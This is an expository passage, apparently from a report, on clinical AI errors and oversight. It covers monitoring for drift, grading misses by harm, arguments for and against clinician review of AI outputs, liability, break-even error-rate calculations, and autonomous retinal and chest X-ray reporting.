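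Feedback from clinicians can also be wrong. In a pilot in Vietnam, a model monitored 15 patients with tetanus, a bacterial infection that causes severe muscle spasms. In one patient, a clinician dismissed five alerts or marked them uncertain within the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. An investigator who counted each dismissal as a false alarm would have blamed the model for warnings that were probably correct.

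### Finding errors that no clinician notices

In an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, a model called BEACON recalculated each patient's risk of organ failure every five minutes. Noori and colleagues looked at its predictions from the eight hours before patients' circulation failed, when the predicted risk should have been high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when the test was more than 22 hours old.

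The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it lowered the risk score when a patient had no recent test. A clinician who saw the score fall might conclude that the patient was improving. The developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their evaluation excluded periods when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

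In New York, MedLog recorded a model's 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so the error barely affected the overall figures. The model's AUC, already low at 0.646, also fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. Reviewing appointments individually could not have revealed either problem.

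Both analyses depended on knowing what happened to the patients. When outcomes arrive late, *TRIAGE* recommends watching for changes in the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence. It also recommends checking subgroups separately, because a stable average can hide a decline in one of them. A hospital can repeat its local validation early if these figures change.

A common way to detect small but persistent changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The hospital chooses a figure to track and measures its normal average (m) and standard deviation. After each period, it updates a running total using the new value (x):

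new total = old total + x − m − k, or 0 if the result is negative

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. Suppose a system usually labels 80% of X-rays normal, with a weekly standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then k is 1 point, and the hospital might set the warning level at four standard deviations, or 8 points.

| Week | X-rays labelled normal | Running total |
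|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1 |
| 2 | 83% | 3 |
| 3 | 84% | 6 |
| 4 | 83% | 8 |
| 5 | 84% | 11 |

No single week is remarkable, but the total passes the warning level in week 5. The system may have started to miss disease, or the hospital may be seeing healthier patients, so someone still has to investigate.

In Bern, Noori and colleagues used this method to track the difference in BEACON's AUC between men and women. The total briefly passed the warning level and then fell, which they attribute to small numbers of patients in some periods. They had estimated the normal variation from only two 18-day periods, so the warning level was unreliable. Small hospitals would often have the same problem.

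*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study using retinal photographs from California, concludes that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. It recommends testing them next on real shifts that a deployed product has encountered. It also notes that these methods require technical knowledge of the product, so an outside auditor may find them harder to apply than the manufacturer.

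Noori and colleagues did not test whether logging reduces harm to patients, but they give one example of a correction. Staff in Bern complained of too many alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The team then stopped sending those alarms to doctors. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many alarms in that hour as those who stayed stable, which suggests that little useful warning was lost.

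### Grading errors by harm

A hospital that logs every use may find more errors than it can investigate, so it has to decide which matter most. Evans and Snead (2024) point out in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* that developers usually train models as if every misclassification were equally bad. Two tools can have the same sensitivity even if one misses a cancer and the other misses mild inflammation.

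Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, graded the mistakes of IGUANA, a tool that sorts slides of bowel tissue into normal and abnormal. Its developers intend it to report normal slides without a pathologist's review. In a test on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, it classed 220 abnormal slides from 164 patients (7.9%) as normal. Pathologists re-examined the slides, and a clinical team used the patients' records to judge what would have happened if the hospital had relied on the tool. They could do this fully for 129 patients.

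| Harm | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | No effect on care | 114 |
| Minimal | Delay of less than three months, or unnecessary non-invasive tests | 10 |
| Minor | Longer delay, or unnecessary invasive tests | 3 |
| Moderate | Moderate illness caused by delay or unnecessary treatment | 1 |
| Major | Death, severe illness, or loss of an organ or its function | 1 |

The most common reason for a harmless miss was that another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease. Almost as often, the tool had missed a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. When Evans and colleagues judged each missed slide as if it were the patient's only one, they found that 57.1% of the misses would have caused some harm. A hospital that usually takes a single biopsy could therefore see much more harm from the same tool.

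The results make IGUANA look safer than its error rate implies, but they rest on judgements about hypothetical events. The pathologists knew the original diagnoses, and one author had helped to develop the tool. One case of major harm among 2,080 patients is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If that rate were typical, a laboratory serving 20,000 such patients would have about ten cases.

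Pathologists also make errors, and many of those are harmless too. Evans and Snead cite a review of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients that found 87 errors, of which 15 would definitely have changed the patient's care and 17 might have. A hospital could compare a tool with its pathologists by how many of their errors would affect care. It would have to grade both on the same scale, because studies of pathologists' errors have used 81 different definitions of a major error.

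A hospital can use grades of harm to decide which reports to investigate first, but an error that harmed no one may still deserve a report. The radiologist's patient was unharmed because she looked at his X-ray carefully, but the same error could harm the next patient with a collapsed lung.

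## Assistive or autonomous: the arguments and the evidence

Researchers broadly agree that clinical AI will make errors that tests have not found, but they disagree about whether a clinician should therefore review every output before it takes effect. The AMA and the American College of Physicians want AI to support doctors' decisions, not replace them. Some critics say that clinicians are an unreliable safeguard, and that requiring their review mainly shifts the blame to them. Others say that where an AI system is better than clinicians, their review will make its results worse.

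### The case for requiring review

The best argument for clinician review is that a hospital rarely knows how often a new system will be wrong on the hospital's own patients. If clinicians correct only a third of the errors, they still prevent more harm the worse the system performs. Like insurance, review can therefore be worthwhile even if its drawbacks slightly outweigh its benefits in most years.

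Clinicians also have information about the patient that the system lacks. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. A system could correctly report that his X-ray looks normal, but he might still need a CT scan.

A flaw in a model can also affect similar patients at every hospital that uses it. But different doctors tend to make different mistakes, so one doctor has a fair chance of correcting another's.

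Finally, review produces evidence. When a clinician and a system disagree, the hospital can find out which was right, and after enough cases it can judge whether review is still worthwhile. A hospital that starts without review has no record of these disagreements.

### The objection that review is an unreliable safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the lump as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

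A clinician in this position could recognise an error and still accept it, because doing so is easier and feels legally safer. The experiments on automation bias could not measure this pressure because their participants could not be sued. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. They argue that this makes overstretched clinicians ultimately responsible for systems whose workings they cannot see.

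Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call such oversight symbolic. They argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that reviewers will miss harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. If a model failed mainly on older women from one ethnic minority, for example, a doctor who sees two such patients a year would have almost no chance of noticing the pattern. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that continuous review is unrealistic and may even add to the risk.

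The legal scholar Nicholson Price reaches a similar conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025). According to the University of Michigan Law School, where he teaches, he thinks clinicians are often unavailable for this role, ineffective in it, or both.

The experiments support much of this criticism. Clinicians missed many planted errors, even when they had training and time. But an unreliable check can still be better than none, and the critics object to relying on review alone. Most of their proposals would keep clinicians involved. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input to a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to bear more of the liability. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators and hospitals, in the short term, to give clinicians clear,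 limited roles and support them with training and monitoring.

In the long term, though, Price wants developers to build and test AI that works without constant oversight, including in places with little medical expertise. This is the more serious challenge to an assistive requirement, because it leaves patients without the service where no clinician is available to review the AI's outputs.

### Who pays for a mistake

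Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws heat away from a machine. A liability sink absorbs the legal blame for a system that she did not design and cannot fully understand. They explain why, under the law of England and Wales as it stood in 2024, an injured patient would probably sue the clinician and her employer instead of the developer:

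- **Claims against the clinician** need less evidence. Her employer may pay the damages through vicarious liability, but this route still requires a finding that she was at fault.
- **Claims against the developer** require the patient to identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when nobody can easily inspect how the software reached its output. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also seems not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware, and it assesses defects at the time of supply, so a faulty later update may not count.
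- **The clinician's own claim for a contribution** from the developer faces the same difficulties, and the developer's contract may exclude it.

American doctors may face legal risk whether they follow an AI recommendation or reject it. According to HealthExec's summary of an analysis by Price and others, a doctor whose patient is harmed is at greater risk of a lawsuit after rejecting an AI recommendation of standard care to give more personalised treatment, or after following an AI recommendation of non-standard treatment. Giving standard care whatever the AI recommends is legally safer, but it removes much of the reason for using the AI.

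Lawton and colleagues point out that software sold as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software sold as diagnostic. Price argues in *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI* (2026) that the FDA's guidance on exempt decision-support software has become an unofficial standard for how clinicians and AI should interact. A developer may therefore choose an assistive design to avoid regulation, whether or not clinicians will catch the software's errors.

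Lawmakers could reduce the unfairness without ending review. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for developers and clinicians to pool the risk through insurance. They also suggest that software show the predicted result of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that the doctor and patient make the decision together. They think clinicians would be more willing to accept liability for a decision they understood and controlled.

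Removing the clinician would leave liability unsettled. Nash and colleagues observe that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the professional who uses it responsible for all resulting decisions. This arrangement makes little sense if no professional sees the case. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and the UK has no established rule.

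### The objection that review makes good AI worse

The other objection came to prominence in August 2026, when the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect AI alone to do better than doctors, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They predict that such systems will be ready for some, perhaps many, workflows by 2030.

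Two of the four authors have a financial interest in that outcome. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of the AI company Curai Health, and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it. Medical Economics lists several of the studies they cite:

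- In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's AMIE favourably for how it drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as accurately as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
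- In a trial with diabetic patients, those whose insulin was adjusted with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

The essay gives two reasons why adding a doctor could make matters worse. Doctors may override good advice because they distrust algorithms, and they may lose skill as they rely on AI. It also draws an analogy with chess, where teams of people and computers were once the strongest players but computers alone had surpassed them by 2017.

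Chess is a limited guide to medicine because a chess program always receives the full position and everyone can see who won. A medical system may receive a blurred photograph or an incomplete history, and its mistakes may not become apparent for years. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing.

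Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that most of these studies measure steps in care, such as collecting information or following guidelines. Improving those steps does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The model advised clinicians, so the trial is not direct evidence about AI working alone.

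Studies that favour AI may also cover only the easier cases. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care that included mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints. The doctors who judged the answers were not blinded. Even so, the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, so a service built on that system would need clinicians for about a fifth of its patients.

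John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, was blunter in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He may be right, but patients' preferences don't show whether a doctor's review improves the model's decisions.

### The break-even error rate

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that clinicians correct, and h the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Then:

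error rate with review = (1 − c) × e + h × (1 − e)

Suppose clinicians correct 60% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| | AI error rate 5% | AI error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that clinicians correct | 300 | 60 |
| Errors that remain | 200 | 40 |
| Harmful overrides | 190 | 198 |
| Total errors after review | 390 (3.9%) | 238 (2.4%) |

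The same clinicians prevent 110 errors with the weaker system and add 138 with the stronger one. They catch most of the errors in both cases, but the stronger system has few errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Review makes no difference to the total when:

e = h / (c + h) = 0.02 / 0.62 = about 3.2%

Above that rate review reduces errors, and below it review adds to them.

This is why the error rate at the site of use matters. Suppose the developer measured an error rate of 1%, but the rate at a new hospital is 5%. If the hospital relied on the developer's figure, it would drop review and have 500 errors per 10,000 cases instead of 390. Review also reduces the increase in errors when the system moves to a new site. The new hospital would have 400 more errors than the original site if neither used review, but 152 more if both did.

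A hospital could estimate its own error rate by checking a sample of outputs against reliable answers. If it found three errors in 300 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.9%, with the upper end just below the break-even rate. Two errors in 200 cases would also be a 1% error rate, but the interval would extend to 3.6%, so the hospital could not tell whether its true rate was below break-even.

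The break-even point also depends heavily on the clinicians.

| Errors corrected | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 2% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Clinicians who trust a system too much may perform like those in the last row, catching few errors but rarely overriding a correct output. Hospitals will seldom know these figures precisely. If clinicians caught 30 of 50 planted errors, for example, the break-even could be anywhere from 2.7% to 4.2%, even if the override rate were known to be exactly 2%.

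The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers, the overrides mostly lead to unnecessary scans, and the hospital considers a missed cancer five times as bad as an unnecessary scan. With the 1% system, the 60 corrected errors would then count as 300, more than the 198 overrides, so review would be worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the overrides also led to missed cancers.

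In the study of CORA, the system that answered dermatologists' questions, CORA was wrong on two of the 16 questions (12.5%). The physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where it was wrong (34%) and overrode at least 61 of the 644 correct answers (9%). At those rates, physicians using CORA would be more accurate than CORA alone only if its error rate exceeded a break-even of about 22%, well above the actual 12.5%. If no physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA agreed with, the physicians were 71% accurate alone and 83% accurate with CORA, while CORA alone was 87.5% accurate. Two wrong answers are too few to show how physicians would respond to CORA's errors in general, but larger bodies of research have found the same ranking.

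### What comparisons of people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments covered many kinds of task, such as detecting fake reviews, and Medical Economics reports that at least 20 were in medicine. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can average results from different tests.

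| People with AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| People or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 |
| People alone, in tasks where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, in tasks where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. One experiment, which used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of interface for different tasks, illustrates the last two rows. In classifying photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

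This supports the claim that review can make good AI worse, but the results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the tasks had little in common with treating patients. The comparison also uses hindsight, because a hospital cannot know whether people or AI alone would do better until it has tested both on its own patients. Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that people and AI should work separately. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the AI and others to people in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

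*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time, which complicates the advice to have clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output.

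There is less evidence on language models. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel), a review of 15 studies with 498 physicians, found that physicians using a model had a small but significant average gain (g = 0.20) over those working without one.

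*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) is a stricter review, with only ten eligible studies. Its pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy came from just two studies, and the confidence interval was so wide that the true effect could have been almost anything. Also based on two studies, scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.9 percentage points, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. AI did not save time on average. It improved the quality of documentation, but about 26–36% of the output contained factual errors. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI.

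### The NOHARM study

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent experiment, which tested advice on 100 cases built from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The paper has since been updated with 2026 models. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A plan scored well if it included the beneficial actions and avoided the harmful ones, with extra weight for actions that could cause or prevent severe harm.

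Wu and colleagues randomly varied which resources 101 US physicians could use. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The physicians did better when they could use AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that GPT-5.4 had suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans.

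Leaving out good advice is much like a harmful override. Still, the physicians contributed something of their own. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians and the model made different errors, so a better way of combining their work might do better than either one.

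The scoring may favour AI. Eight language models suggested the actions that the specialists rated, so an action that occurred only to a human doctor might have earned no credit. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, which could penalise a busy doctor who would arrange follow-up without writing it down.

The AI systems were also not safe enough to follow blindly. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because the advice left something out. But Wu and colleagues note that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so for a patient who cannot see a specialist, imperfect advice may be much better than none.

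Researchers can also combine diagnoses from physicians and AI models without letting either make the final decision. UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study that used more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians. The researchers had five language models diagnose the same cases, then simulated groups of physicians, groups of models and mixed groups, and the mixed groups did best. Because the physicians had answered without seeing the models' output, automation bias could not affect them. But this method requires several independent opinions on each case, which most hospitals could not afford for routine work.

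### What happens when the model is bad

Most comparisons use a reasonably good model. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, deliberately used bad ones. The researchers, who work for the drug company Novartis, used spinal X-rays from two trials of a drug for inflammatory arthritis of the spine. Normally, two radiologists score each patient's X-rays for damage, and some disagreements go to arbitration. The researchers simulated two ways of replacing part of this work:

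- As an **independent reader**, the AI replaced the second radiologist, and its score counted towards the result.
- As a **supporting reader**, the AI only checked the first radiologist's score. If they disagreed, a second radiologist read the X-rays. The AI's score never counted towards the result.

With a trained model of moderate accuracy, all the methods gave an average damage score of about 10. The researchers then substituted a model that scored every part of the spine at random. The average rose to 18.9 when this model was used as an independent reader. When it was used as a supporting reader, the scores stayed reliable, because its scores differed from the first radiologist's so often that a second radiologist read nearly everything. In a hospital, a supporting reader like this would cost more to run as it got worse but would do little direct harm.

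The trained model's own errors caused a similar problem in the other trial, whose patients had much less spinal damage. Among patients given the drug, the average starting score was 0.78 with two radiologists, 0.73 with AI as a supporting reader, and 1.18 with AI as an independent reader. The model had done acceptably on the original population, so nobody would have predicted this from the first trial alone.

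These results are good evidence for keeping the AI's output out of the final answer until someone has tested the model locally. They are weaker evidence about ordinary assistive systems, because the radiologists had scored the X-rays without seeing any AI output, so a bad model could not mislead them. A random model is also easy to catch because its scores differ from everyone else's, but a model that made the same mistakes as the first radiologist would not trigger a second reading. The study also does not test autonomy, because at least one radiologist read every patient's X-rays under both methods.

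### Autonomous retinal screening

IDx-DR is the clearest example of autonomy in use. In its trial, the system gave the wrong result for 90 of 819 patients (11%), many of them wrongly flagged. An eye specialist who corrected 60% of its errors and wrongly overrode 2% of its correct results would reduce the error rate to about 6%. At those rates, a specialist's review reduces errors whenever the system's own error rate is above 3.2%.

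But primary care offices use IDx-DR because they have no eye specialist. If a specialist had to review every photograph, patients would lose the immediate result, and some might never return for the later one. The fair comparison is therefore between an imperfect immediate result and a better one that comes later. For a patient who would otherwise have no eye examination, even a system that misses one case in eight is a large improvement.

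Such a system can also limit what it decides alone. IDx-DR divides the work in advance by leaving positive results to a specialist, an approach that Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should study more. The Thai clinics' trouble with rejected photographs shows that such a division needs testing where people will use it.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays in the UK

British radiologists have proposed a similar division for chest X-rays. An AI system would report the normal ones without a radiologist, and radiologists would read the rest. According to Nash and colleagues, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. A patient with lung cancer could wait behind many healthy people.

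To avoid missing disease, developers would set the system to report an X-ray as normal only when its confidence is very high. In studies, systems set this way have achieved sensitivities above 99%, but specificities of only 28–67%. If a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, a system with a sensitivity of 99% would report about 50 of the abnormal ones as normal.

| | Specificity 28% | Specificity 67% |
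|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays reported by AI alone | 1,400 | 3,350 |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly reported as normal | 50 | 50 |
| X-rays left for radiologists | 8,550 | 6,600 |
| Share of AI's "normal" reports that are wrong | 3.4% | 1.5% |

The system would save radiologists about 15% to 34% of the readings, less than the 99% figure might suggest. Whether 50 missed abnormalities are acceptable depends on what they are and how many a radiologist would have missed. Nash and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system should at least meet the professional standard for people who report chest X-rays.

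They also point out that "normal" has no agreed definition. An X-ray showing old scars may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease but not in a healthy 25-year-old. A broader definition would let the system report more X-rays, but some of those reports would leave out findings that matter.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit has a European CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality, the first approval of its kind. British hospitals cannot legally use it that way until the UK changes its rules on medical radiation, which require a human operator to sign each report. Article 22 of the UK's data protection law may also give patients the right to refuse a decision made entirely by software, in which case hospitals would need a separate route for those who refuse. Many might, since in one survey 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology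 but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

Autonomous clinical AI faces financial and legal obstacles in the United States. According to epocrates' report on the *JAMA* essay, insurers have no general payment category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules are based on the assumption that a clinician is supervising. Billing codes exist for some services, such as automated retinal imaging.

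### What would replace the clinician

A hospital that removes the reviewing clinician has to find another way to do each part of her job.

| What the clinician does | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Notices an unreadable or unfamiliar input | Quality checks and abstention, tested on local inputs |
| Notices a wrong result | A local test before use, then regular audits of random cases |
| Notices that results have changed | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and outcomes, including by subgroup |
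| Knows the patient's symptoms and history | A simple way for the referring doctor to request a radiologist's review |
| Takes responsibility for the decision | A clear agreement on whether the hospital or the developer is liable |
| Stops a harmful decision | A named person who can switch the system off, with limits set in advance |

Audits matter most for patients whom the system clears, because no specialist will otherwise look at them. Nash and colleagues warn that autonomy removes the usual quality check, in which radiologists compare one another's reports, and that too few problems with medical devices are reported for incident reports to replace it. They propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. This could also help radiologists because, if they saw only abnormal X-rays, they might become worse at recognising a normal one, and trainees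 might never learn to.

The auditors should not know which X-rays the AI has cleared, or the word "normal" may influence them too. A hospital could mix the audit cases, unlabelled, into the ordinary worklist. Those patients would also get a radiologist's report, so the audit would correct some errors while measuring them.

Auditors must check many cases to show that serious misses are rare. If they check n cleared cases and find no serious miss, the true rate is probably below 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To show that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared patients has a serious missed finding, they would need about 3,000 audits with no such miss. In the example with 67% specificity, that is nearly all of the 3,400 X-rays the system would clear out of 10,000. A hospital would therefore have to start by reviewing almost every cleared X-ray, and could switch to auditing a sample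 only once the results supported it.

Price also proposes random checks after release, and he wants the FDA to require tests with minimal clinician involvement before approval. Such tests would show how a system performs when nobody corrects it, whereas expert reviewers in a trial can hide a system's weakness by correcting its errors. A hospital would still have to repeat the test after a change of scanner, software or patient population, and return to full review if the error rate rose above its limit.
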